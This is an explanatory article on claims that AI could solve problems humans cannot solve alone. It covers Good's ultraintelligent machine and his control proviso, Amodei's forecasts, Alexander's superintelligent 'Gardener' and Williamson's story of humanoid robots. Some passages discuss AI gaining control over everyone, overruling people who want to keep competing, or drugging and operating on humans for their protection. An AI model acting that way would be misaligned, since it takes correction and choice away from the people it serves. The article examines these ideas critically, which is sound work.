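# The promise that AI will solve problems humans cannot solve alone, and how fiction, essays and scenarios present it

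## What is the claim that AI could solve problems people cannot?

Many writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), including several who run AI companies, claim that sufficiently capable systems could solve problems that humanity has failed to solve alone. The usual examples are disease, poverty, clean energy and the open questions of physics. Parts of the idea go back to the 1820s. Some authors imagine a better tool for scientists, while others imagine a machine that replaces them.

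### The weak form and the strong form

The weak form of the claim is that AI helps experts work faster. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), James Manyika, a research executive at Google, interviews Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hassabis says that for the next decade or so, hypotheses will come from human experts, and AI tools will make those experts perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. He is unsure what will happen after that, though he thinks the systems may become more like collaborators.

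The strong form of the claim is that AI will find and carry out solutions that no group of people could. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed something close to this in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined people teaching a machine how it was made, then asking it to design a larger and cheaper successor. People could give such machines all the hardest problems of science. He expected medicine to advance by "giant strides every month", with human researchers perhaps reduced to a minor role. The machines could also make useful political and economic suggestions, partly to address problems they had caused, since an end to disease would bring overpopulation and efficient robots would bring unemployment.

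People in the current debate often use two terms for the AI systems that the strong form of the claim depends on. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes of *powerful AI*, meaning systems that outdo top experts in most fields, work on their own for days or weeks, and run as millions of fast copies. *Superintelligence* means something more capable still, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Brundage (2015) gives much the same definition in a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

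There is no sharp line between the two forms. A program might produce an answer that no team of people would have reached and still be a tool, so long as people chose the problem, checked the result and decided what to do with it. In the strong form, people do only some of those steps, or none. The strong form also includes putting discoveries to use, such as turning a drug formula into a treatment that patients receive.

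### Four senses of "cannot solve alone"

"Cannot", like "solve", is used loosely here. It covers at least four situations, and extra intelligence helps more in some of them than in others.

Sometimes the answer is too complex for people to find. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. An average protein has roughly 10<sup>300</sup> possible shapes, according to Hassabis and Manyika, so checking them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned from known structures which patterns go with which amino acid sequences, and it uses those patterns to search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Its predictions are approximate but accurate enough for laboratory scientists to use.

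Sometimes people know how to get the answer and there are too few of them, or too little time. Biologists can work out a protein's shape by experiment. Over thirty or forty years they did so for about 150,000 proteins, using expensive equipment such as electron microscopes, while the number of proteins known to science is about 200 million. At that average pace the whole set would take at least 40,000 years. DeepMind ran AlphaFold on all 200 million within a year. (The comparison flatters the program a little, since the biologists were measuring and AlphaFold predicts.)

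A *coordination problem* persists because each party gains by not cooperating, even though all would gain if all cooperated. In a conversation at Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) introduces and transcribes, Hassabis says that the leading AI companies are in a prisoners' dilemma, the standard model of such a problem. Suppose two companies can each either release a new system now or spend six more months making it safe. Releasing now wins the market if the rival waits, and avoids losing it if the rival also releases. Each company therefore does better by releasing whatever the other does, and both end up with less safety than either wanted. Hassabis says that the heads of the companies understand this and that none of them wants a catastrophe. The problem is not purely one of coordination, because he also says that leading scientists would not agree on a short list of safety checks,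 so part of the solution is still unknown.

Finally, people may disagree about the goal. Hassabis told the same audience that even if the technology and the economics turn out well, people will still face the harder question of how society should evolve and what they should count as virtue, meaning and purpose. He wants great philosophers to work on it. Two people can want different things from a world without scarcity even if neither is missing a fact that a smarter adviser could supply. Some disagreements about goals do rest on factual mistakes, and better information might settle those, but it is hard to say how many.

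More intelligence plainly addresses excessive complexity and shortages of expert time. Its bearing on cooperation is indirect, and on disputed goals doubtful. Hassabis's own tests for a suitable problem point the same way. Hassabis and Manyika list three features that DeepMind looks for, given the techniques of the day:

- a huge space of possible combinations, too large for brute force;
- enough data to learn the layout of that space, or a simulator that can generate more;
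- a clear objective to maximise or minimise.

Protein folding has all three, and its objective is to minimise the molecule's free energy. A dispute about what a society is for lacks the objective by definition. In a coordination problem, each party may have a clear objective, but the problem as a whole has several.

Better reasoning could still help rivals cooperate, for instance by finding a bargain that each side prefers to the race, or an easier way to check that the other side is keeping its word. Good went further, joking that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would presumably decide at a summit conference to join into one, which he called "a possible route to world government". But the merger would settle the conflict only if both governments agreed to let the machines decide, which is the sort of agreement they could not reach.

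Complexity might also limit what AI can do. An associate editor of the volume in which Good's essay appeared added a note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress. The note's example, psychical research, is dated, but the logical point is still valid. More recently, an article in The Conversation replied to an essay by Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI. Altman's optimism rests on deep learning, the technique of training large artificial neural networks on data, and the article argues that not every problem can be reduced to pattern matching or has enough data for the technique to work. This seems right as a criticism of the claim that "AI will solve everything", and Hassabis concedes much of it when he requires data or a simulator. It is a weaker objection to the strong form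 of the claim, whose defenders mean machines that can do whatever human reasoners do, only better.

### From Babbage's engine to the last invention

In *A letter to Sir Humphry Davy, Bart., President of the Royal Society* (1822), the English mathematician Charles Babbage proposed a machine to relieve a shortage of time and patience. It would take over the repetitive arithmetic behind printed mathematical tables, which he called "one of the lowest operations of human intellect". His engine worked by the method of differences. In one trial he used the formula x² + x + 41, which gives 41, 43, 47, 53 for x = 0, 1, 2, 3. The gaps between these numbers are 2, 4, 6, and each gap exceeds the one before it by 2. Given its starting numbers, the engine can therefore produce the rest of the table by addition alone. A friend who copied down the output kept ahead of the machine at first, but lost his lead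 when the numbers reached four figures.

Babbage calculated the saving for a real case, a set of tables commissioned by the French government that filled seventeen large folio volumes. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight skilled calculators turned them into starting numbers, and sixty to eighty people, most of whom knew only basic arithmetic, did the adding and subtracting. He estimated that with the engine, twelve calculators could do the work of ninety-six. He later explained the economic principle behind this in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, writing that dividing mental labour avoids the loss that comes from employing an accomplished mathematician on the lowest processes of arithmetic. This is only the weak claim, since Babbage does not suggest here that the engine might find the formulas.

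In 1951 Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control, in a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas. Eight years later, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) described how this might happen. A good enough machine could design a better one, an "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over every problem of science and technology to the machines and no longer need to work. Good thought the outcome could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

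Good had already raised two ideas that are part of the present debate. His advice about the machines' aim is an early statement of *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. He also described an *existential risk*, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, and presented it as the alternative to Utopia that the same development could bring.

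Good's best-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, until an "intelligence explosion" had left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats Good's reasoning about machine design as the basic argument for an intelligence explosion.

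In the same sentence, Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Control*, in the sense used today, is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. It differs from alignment, since people might control a badly aligned system by catching its errors and switching it off. Read literally, Good's condition is odd, because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and so would depend on its cooperation before they had control. Controlling the machine then becomes another problem that people may be unable to solve alone, and whether anyone can meet the condition is still in dispute.

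Quotations often drop the proviso. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends the sentence after "ever make". A Gizmodo article criticizes writers for nearly always leaving out both the proviso and the opening line about survival. Together, the two omitted parts show that Good thought humanity needed the machine and that the benefit depended on keeping it docile, which makes him look neither simply enthusiastic nor simply alarmist.

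### Vinge, Kurzweil and Hassabis

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, quoted Good's sentence with its condition but thought Good had not taken the idea far enough. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that the machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He used the word *singularity* for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future stop working. He argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world. Humans can run the trials in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster, and a mind that ran them faster still would open a similar gap between itself and us. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

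Vinge also separated thinking faster from thinking better. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind running at much higher speed and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a different quality. (These terms describe kinds of mind and do not match the weak and strong claims about AI.) He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. The question bears on what it means to say that people "cannot" solve a problem. If the only obstacle is a shortage of expert time, speed is enough. If the answer is too complex for people to find, speed may be enough, as it would be for a calculation that is merely long, or it may never be enough. Vinge suspected that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the faster kind.

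He also proposed a more modest route, which he called intelligence amplification. People and computers would work in better partnerships, such as mixed human and computer teams at chess tournaments. He guessed that this was an easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI alone. He had hoped to find that it was also clearly safer, but admitted that he had not.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much wider public, mainly through his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The book extrapolated from the exponential improvement of information technology and predicted the singularity for 2045. A website of Kurzweil's writings also republished Vinge's 1993 essay under the title *What is the Singularity?*. Vinge had warned that the human era would end, but Kurzweil looked forward to people merging with their machines. Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded in 2008, said it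 would apply exponential technologies to the world's biggest challenges.

When Hassabis and his co-founders sought money for DeepMind in 2010, he recalls in the conversation that McDowell transcribes, step one of their plan was to solve intelligence and step two was to "use it to solve everything else". The plan confused investors. By solving intelligence he meant building artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. By "everything else" he meant the big questions of science, along with medicine, and he wanted new tools because there were too many such questions for one lifetime. The company, now called Google DeepMind, states its aim more cautiously as solving "some of the hardest scientific and engineering challenges of our time".

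Hassabis says that the second step has since grown well beyond science and medicine. He expects AI to help with climate and energy, and would worry much more about those problems if nothing like AI were coming. But he looks to cooperation among company leaders and some form of fast-moving regulation to address the race between their companies.

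## How does the argument run from more intelligence to solved problems?

DeepMind's founders planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The second step needs an argument that more intelligence would solve other problems. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei makes that argument in detail for biology, then extends it to mental illness, poverty and government, mostly with less confidence as he goes. Other writers base the same promise on the hope that AI could end the rivalries that stop people from cooperating, or that it could protect humanity from other catastrophes.

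### The argument for biology

Amodei assumes that powerful AI will arrive and asks what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards. He thought it might come as early as 2026 or take much longer. The system would have no body, but it could order materials, operate laboratory equipment and give instructions to people. Its copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would run at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed and could work separately or together.

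Laid out as premises and a conclusion, his case for biology runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI exists in millions of copies and is aligned.
2. It can do nearly everything that biologists do, including the design and direction of experiments.
3. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and most of the rest follows from such discoveries.
4. Talent is the main thing that limits the rate of these discoveries, so powerful AI could raise the rate at least tenfold.
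5. The delays that remain, such as experiments and clinical trials, are short enough to fit into five to ten years.
6. Therefore powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei calls this outcome the *compressed 21st century*. He mostly assumes the first premise. He says an unaligned system would bring the discussion back to the risks of AI, which he sets aside in this essay.

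With his second premise, Amodei answers a common doubt among biologists, who say AI can analyse their data but cannot produce more or better data. He thinks they have the wrong picture of AI. He has in mind a virtual biologist that runs the whole research process, much as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students which experiments to do. If he is right, the doubt applies much less to powerful AI than to today's specialised programs.

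For the third premise he lists discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T, a therapy that reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Most items on his list are tools for measuring or intervening in living systems, and a good tool speeds up everyone who uses it. He doesn't count the discoveries, and he hedges both figures with "perhaps" and "arguably".

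A lot depends on the clause about the rest of biology. Suppose that major discoveries bring half of all progress, and that only they speed up tenfold. If the two halves simply add together, biology moves 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years of progress. But if every advance needs a major discovery and then ordinary work that used to take just as long, biology moves only about 1.8 times as fast, because the ordinary work hasn't sped up. The full tenfold requires faster ordinary work too, which is why Amodei's argument depends on an AI that does nearly everything biologists do.

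He has several reasons for thinking that talent limits the rate of discovery. A tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry CRISPR as part of their immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Successful projects are often small and poorly funded, so money alone does not seem to produce them. He also thinks many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

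This evidence is suggestive, but some of it has other explanations. A scientist who has made one great discovery gets better students, equipment and funding, which may help with the next. Amodei also says that discoveries often wait for years because other scientists will not support a promising direction, and cites the inventor of mRNA vaccines. In such cases someone already had the idea but lacked support. A country of geniuses might need less support or be better at winning it, but that is a different claim from saying that more talent produces more ideas. CRISPR fits his argument better, because the facts were available and nobody had put them together.

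### Returns to intelligence and the five limiting factors

Amodei borrows a way of thinking from economics to work out what powerful AI would do. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. He applies the same reasoning to intelligence. The *returns to intelligence* on a task are how much faster or better it gets done when more intelligence is applied to it. A *limiting factor* is whatever holds the task back once intelligence is plentiful. He uses these ideas to reach a position between two simpler views, both of which he rejects. One is that powerful AI would solve every scientific and engineering problem within days. The other is that extra intelligence would add very little, because data and social obstacles already set the pace of progress.

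He lists five limiting factors:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligence might do little better, except by speeding up the construction of a larger accelerator.
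- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments stop people from using things that work. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation needs some minimum of energy.

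Most of these factors become less limiting with time, and only physical laws are absolute. A clever enough researcher who lacks data can build an instrument to collect it, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. Amodei therefore expects these factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but less so later, as intelligence makes it possible to get around more and more of them.

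The framework also qualifies Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Amodei thinks that powerful AI will probably help to build more powerful AI, but that this will affect the world less than people imagine. For example, even a much more intelligent system would have to wait for laboratory mice to grow during an experiment.

Amodei lists things that might limit a task but does not measure them. Predicting how long a cancer cure would take requires knowing how many rounds of experiments it needs and how long each lasts, which nobody knows in advance. He accepts that the details of his forecasts will almost certainly be wrong.

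### Why tenfold and not a hundredfold

Amodei argues that millions of geniuses could speed up biology tenfold but not a hundredfold, because some experiments have to happen in sequence and each has a delay that thinking can't remove. Suppose a project takes ten years, with nine spent on thinking and planning and one spent waiting for animals to grow. An infinitely fast thinker would still need a year, so the project could speed up at most tenfold. To fit a century of progress into one year, researchers would have to get many things right on the first attempt, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes.

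He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. This seems odd, because 1,000 years of progress in ten is the same hundredfold rate. The difference is that a fixed delay limits how soon the first results can appear, but not how many projects can run at once. If every discovery needed three year-long experiments in sequence, none would be ready before the end of the third year, but a thousand could be ready then. A period of five to ten years leaves time for that delay. This works only for discoveries that do not depend on one another, so his estimate that most of them are independent matters here too.

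Clinical trials add a further delay. Amodei expects trials of very effective drugs to go faster, taking about a year each.

### The forecasts, and how his confidence falls

Amodei gives his forecasts as guesses about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and attaches reservations to most of them.

| Problem | What he thinks possible | His reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving strains may resist; eradication also depends on reducing poverty |
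| Cancer | Falls of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases | Some rare and difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases by embryo screening, and perhaps cures for most living patients | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may hold out longest |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
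| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatments for most conditions, including depression and schizophrenia | Conditions that arise from the brain's structure may be harder |
| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the period |
| Health in poor countries | Perhaps half of the new health benefits reach even the poorest countries | This needs a huge effort from governments, charities and AI companies |
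| Growth in poor countries | 20% a year | A "dream scenario", and not what happens by default |

He expects better treatment for diabetes, obesity, heart disease and autoimmune disease, and thinks most of them are easier problems than cancer. He also expects people to gain full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. His argument about mental illness is mostly the same as the one about biology, but he adds that researchers can experiment on artificial neural networks far more easily than on living brains. He thinks some of what they learn will apply to brains too.

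Readers can check the trends behind some of these forecasts. Amodei writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, so human science is already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace the death rate would fall by about 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100 years, which supports his claim about most cancer. But the 95% fall in deaths that he forecasts would take almost 150 years, somewhat more than a compressed century of progress at the present pace. The trend he cites also doesn't measure new cases.

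Amodei says he is less sure about economics. He thinks technology has high returns to intelligence, while an economy has many human constraints and a good deal of intrinsic complexity. He doubts that even a powerful AI could plan a whole economy centrally, and does not think governments should let it try. Corruption adds to the difficulty because it deepens poverty, which in turn leads to more corruption. He also worries that automation could close off the usual path to wealth for countries that have not yet industrialised, and that some people will refuse the new technologies.

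He is more hopeful about delivering medicine to poor countries than about making them rich. Governments and health agencies have run successful campaigns against smallpox, and a vaccine that works after one dose is far easier to distribute than a drug patients need every time they fall ill. He also expects AI to improve crops and make clean energy cheaper, though he says technology is only part of what holds back progress on climate change.

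He makes almost no forecast about government and peace. He sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will by its nature favour democracy, because both sides in a conflict can use it, and it could make propaganda and surveillance more effective. His hopes depend on a plan for democracies to take the lead, and he admits that some of his ideas for better government may be unrealistically utopian.

Amodei's confidence roughly depends on why people cannot solve a problem alone. He is most confident where the answer is complex or experts are scarce, and least confident where people must cooperate or want different things. Hassabis agrees with him on this, although Amodei expects far more from AI within a decade.

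### Checking the growth forecast

Amodei puts output per head in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 a year, against about $75,000 in the United States. He says that growth of 20% a year would bring the region to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with the help of AI, and the other half from the natural spread of new technology. Starting from $2,000:

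- after 5 years, 2,000 × 1.2<sup>5</sup> ≈ $5,000;
- after 10 years, 2,000 × 1.2<sup>10</sup> ≈ $12,400.

China's output per head was roughly $13,000 in 2024 at market exchange rates, which seem to be the basis of Amodei's other figures. His forecast growth would therefore reach that level only at the far end of his range, or slightly beyond it. Reaching it in five years, the near end, would take growth of about 45% a year.

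Amodei's 20% figure is for growth in total output, but the population of sub-Saharan Africa is also growing, by about 2.5% a year. If that continued, output per person would grow by about 17% a year and reach about $9,700 after ten years. The region would need about twelve years to catch up with present-day China.

He also writes that the same growth would raise much of the rest of the developing world above the present US level. To get there within ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,100 per head, close to where China already is. Most developing countries start far lower, so this part of the forecast looks too strong even if the growth happens.

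The 20% annual growth rate is the larger assumption. Half of it would come from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies sustained about 10% a year in the late 20th century, and Amodei treats their success as evidence that applying more intelligence to economic decisions brings high returns. Growth of 10% would raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person only to about $5,200 in ten years. New technology would have to add another 10% to growth that already matched the best historical cases. Better decisions also require governments to accept the advice, and Amodei expects some of them to be sceptical.

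### Would people live to 150?

Amodei's case for doubling the human lifespan starts from the 20th century, when life expectancy nearly doubled, from about 40 years to about 75. He therefore calls a second doubling, to 150, "on trend".

Whether a life expectancy of 150 is on trend depends on how one describes the trend. Life expectancy rose by 35 years in the 20th century, which multiplied it by almost 1.9. Adding another 35 years gives 110, and only multiplying again gives a figure close to 150. The historical record looks much more like addition. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier finding that female life expectancy in the leading country rose by a steady three months a year for 160 years. A century at that pace adds 25 years.

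The gains also came largely from preventing early deaths. Life expectancy at birth is an average over everyone born, so the death of a baby lowers it far more than the death of a 70-year-old. Suppose a quarter of all babies in a society die at birth and everyone else dies at 60, which gives a life expectancy of 45. If doctors save all the babies, the figure rises to 60, although still nobody lives past 60. Once almost every child survives, preventing child deaths can raise life expectancy little further.

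Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) measured this effect in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* by following people born in the same year. In Switzerland, life expectancy rose by an average of 0.52 years per birth year for people born between 1900 and 1938. Lower mortality before the age of five accounted for 0.24 years of that gain, and lower mortality after 60 for only 0.11. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the average gain fell to 0.20 years, and more than half of that drop came from smaller gains among the youngest children. Across 23 rich countries and six forecasting methods, Andrade and colleagues expect gains in the leading country to be 37% to 52% smaller than before. None of the groups they studied reaches a life expectancy of 100. Some of the methods had underestimated past gains, but not by enough to explain the whole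 slowdown.

The best-known case against a second doubling of lifespan came out in the same month as Amodei's essay. S. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health at the University of Illinois at Chicago, had predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that he and his colleagues tested the prediction on death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Gains had slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 can expect to reach 100. They conclude that "radical life extension", meaning gains of about 0.3 years every year, is implausible in this century unless new technologies slow ageing itself.

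The study also shows how much harder each extra year has become. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from the longevity foundation behind lifespan.io, raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require 20.3% fewer deaths at every age. Reaching 110 would require curing most of today's major causes of death. Amodei predicts something close to those cures. If all his forecasts about disease came true, life expectancy might reach around 110. The remaining 40 years would have to come from slowing ageing.

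Several researchers who are hopeful about longer lives accept the data but object to the word "implausible". Aubrey de Grey, who heads a foundation for research on ageing, says in the same article that the study gives no reason to think that breakthroughs against ageing will not come. Steven Austad, a biologist, bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. He says the new paper changes nothing, since both men always agreed that a breakthrough would have to happen first. The study says its limits are "not brick walls".

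Bonnet and colleagues studied 450 regions of Western Europe and found that gains in life expectancy had hardly slowed in the regions where people live longest. In the 2010s, life expectancy in those regions still rose by about 77 days a year for men and 44 for women, which suggests that the slower countries have room to catch up. Over a century, though, those rates would add only about 21 years for men and 12 for women.

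Amodei anticipated part of the objection in a footnote. He grants that curing diseases and slowing ageing are biologically different, but looks at the overall trend instead. He argues that any smooth trend in something complex is the sum of many unlike parts, so human science would probably have found some way to continue this one. There is a partial precedent, since most of the gains early in the 20th century came from infants and younger adults, and more came later from older people as doctors learned to treat the diseases of age. But the reply works only if the trend is smooth and still going, and the slowdown since 1990 counts against that. The reply also doesn't explain how a trend of about three months a year would produce a doubling.

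Apart from the trend, Amodei cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% and some turtles that live for 200 years. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, though not that a human can. The rat results are more relevant, but the same increase on a human average of 75 years would give only 94 to 113 years.

The dispute affects how far the compressed 21st century can support this forecast. Amodei asks what human scientists would achieve unaided in the next hundred years, then fits that progress into a decade. If they would have learned to slow ageing by 2100, as Austad expects, his method supports a forecast of longer lives. If not, speeding up their work tenfold would not be enough, and powerful AI would have to find something that human scientists would have missed. It might well do so, but the comparison with a century of human research would no longer support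 the forecast.

The speed of the outside world also matters most for ageing, because a trial that waits to see whether people live longer takes decades. Amodei proposes a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would let researchers judge a treatment within months or years. The marker would have to keep tracking ageing even after researchers began designing drugs to improve the marker, and only long studies could fully confirm that it did. Amodei accepts that people might double the human lifespan within the decade without yet knowing it.

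### AI as a way out of coordination problems

A tenfold increase in discoveries does not stop people from competing in ways that hurt them all. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, hoped that AI might also stop such competition. His essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes coordination problems with many competitors, which he calls multipolar traps. He calls the pressure that drives these competitors Moloch, after the god to whom parents in the Bible sacrifice their children.

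In this trap, competition can eliminate anything that people value but that does not help them compete. Suppose several factories treat their waste, and one stops. It can now charge less than its rivals, who must also stop or go out of business. Soon none of them treats its waste, although all the owners might have preferred a clean river.

Alexander says several things have kept this process in check, including spare resources, physical limits on what competitors could do, and occasional coordination. He argues that technology will weaken these restraints. National governments can stop a trap inside their borders, but they compete with each other and so fall into larger ones. He concludes that the best hope is a "Gardener", a power that stands above all the competitors and looks after human values, and that a superintelligence could fill the role.

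This argument requires more than Amodei's. One system, or one group of systems acting together, would have to become strong enough to stop everyone else from competing with it. It would have to hold human values permanently, because nothing else could correct it. People would also have to agree on what those values are, or accept the system's decision. Alexander knows that a single power able to coordinate everyone could become a tyrant, but he still prefers that risk to the trap.

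His critics question whether the trap is as hard to escape as he thinks. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that he assumes people are completely selfish, and argues that the outlook improves a great deal if they are only 95% selfish. The factory example does depend on conditions that real markets often don't meet. If customers will pay a little more for a clean river, or if the owners can afford a slightly lower profit, some factories can keep treating their waste.

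Another reply, *Earth a status report* on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that large systems tend to decay from within, and that competition between them has so far been the only robust remedy. A world government may decay too, with no rival to replace it. An AI Gardener might avoid the causes of decay in human institutions, but its supporters would have to show that it would before giving it control, because they would have no chance to try again.

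Amodei's limiting factors create a further difficulty for Alexander. If experiments, factories and human consent slow down even a very intelligent system, it is harder for one system to gain a lead that no rival can ever close. Amodei also assumes that an aligned AI would respect laws and people's choices, but a Gardener would sometimes have to overrule people who wanted to keep competing, unless they had all agreed in advance to let it.

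### AI as protection against other catastrophes

The remaining route treats AI as a defence against other existential risks, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war. AI could also add to global risk, and the title of an influential chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), covers both possibilities. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is best known for warning about the dangers of AI. Bostrom set out the case for AI as a defence in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he distinguishes the danger of staying in a situation from the danger of passing through a change.

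The total risk from living with nuclear weapons grows with every year that passes. The danger of building the first superintelligence comes mostly from the transition itself, which people face once, and a success could then reduce the other dangers. Bostrom also argues that the order of inventions matters. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help people handle the dangerous technologies that follow. If those technologies come first, humanity has to survive them without that help and then still face the risks of superintelligence.

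Suppose, as a made-up example, that all existential risks other than superintelligence together amount to 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century. If a superintelligence arrived after ten years and removed these risks completely, humanity would face only about 1%. Building it would then improve the chance of surviving the century only if doing so carried a risk of less than about 8.6%. A higher annual risk or a longer period would make a more dangerous project look worthwhile. The result depends almost entirely on these numbers, and nobody knows their true values.

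The argument also assumes that people can tell whether the system they are building is safe enough. Yudkowsky (2006) opens a draft of the same chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Someone who made that mistake would underestimate the risk of building the system, so the comparison would wrongly favour going ahead.

Finally, AI has to help defenders more than attackers. This is easy to believe for natural threats, because an asteroid does not adapt to our defences. It is harder to believe for human threats, because the knowledge that helps a laboratory design a vaccine may also help someone design a disease, and, as Amodei points out, both sides of a conflict can use AI. A single superintelligence in charge of everyone's defence could avoid that problem, but it would need as much power and trust as Alexander's Gardener.

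## How has fiction shown machines that solve human problems?

Decades before Alexander described his Gardener, novelists and film-makers imagined machines that end war and poverty and then keep running the world. Their stories suggest what life under such machines might be like, though they can't show what real AI will do. Six works differ widely in what the machine solves, who makes decisions afterwards and what people lose.

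### Four hopes, each with its fear

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four main hopes, each with a parallel fear:

- *immortality*, the hope of a much longer life, with the fear of *inhumanity*, in which people change so much that they lose their identity;
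- *ease*, a life free of work, with *obsolescence*, in which nobody needs people's work any more;
- *gratification*, in which AI fulfils people's desires, with *alienation*, in which people no longer need each other;
- *dominance*, or power over others, with *uprising*, in which the AI turns against its owners.

Each pair of a hope and a fear describes roughly one development from two sides. If machines can do a person's work, she no longer has to work, but nobody has to employ her either. Cave and Dihal argue that a hope turns into its matching fear as people lose control. This is true almost by definition for dominance and uprising, but it fits the other pairs less well. Someone could freely choose every treatment that prolonged her life and still become a person she would once have disowned. A factory owner with complete control over his robots can still put his workers out of a job, so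 for obsolescence it matters who has control.

In a lecture on imagined machines, Dihal explains that hopes for such machines are unstable because fulfilling them would require humanlike qualities, which would also give a machine the autonomy to refuse. Babbage's engine could not refuse to add, but it also could not be a friend or run a hospital. A machine that could do those jobs would have to judge what people need without waiting for orders, and it might judge that it should do something else.

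Her point is about how people imagine AI, and may not hold for every real system. A program can be clever at choosing how to reach a goal without being able to choose a different goal. Machines can also be dangerous when they obey rather than refuse, as Jack Williamson showed with robots that do exactly what their inventor told them to do.

### Williamson's perfect servants

Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1947. Its main character, Underhill, sells household robots in a small town until robots called humanoids arrive from another planet and ruin his business. The humanoids cook, build and govern better than any person. Their inventor, Sledge, had helped create weapons that devastated his world in a war. He built the humanoids to prevent another war and gave them one rule, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm.

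The humanoids end war, crime and drudgery. But almost everything people enjoy carries some risk, so the order to guard people leaves little they may do for themselves. The humanoids forbid people to drive or use sharp tools, and they give drugs or brain surgery to anyone who stays unhappy. Sledge tries to destroy the central machine that directs the humanoids and fails. They operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, with no memory of inventing them. Underhill is afraid of the same operation, so he tells them he is happy.

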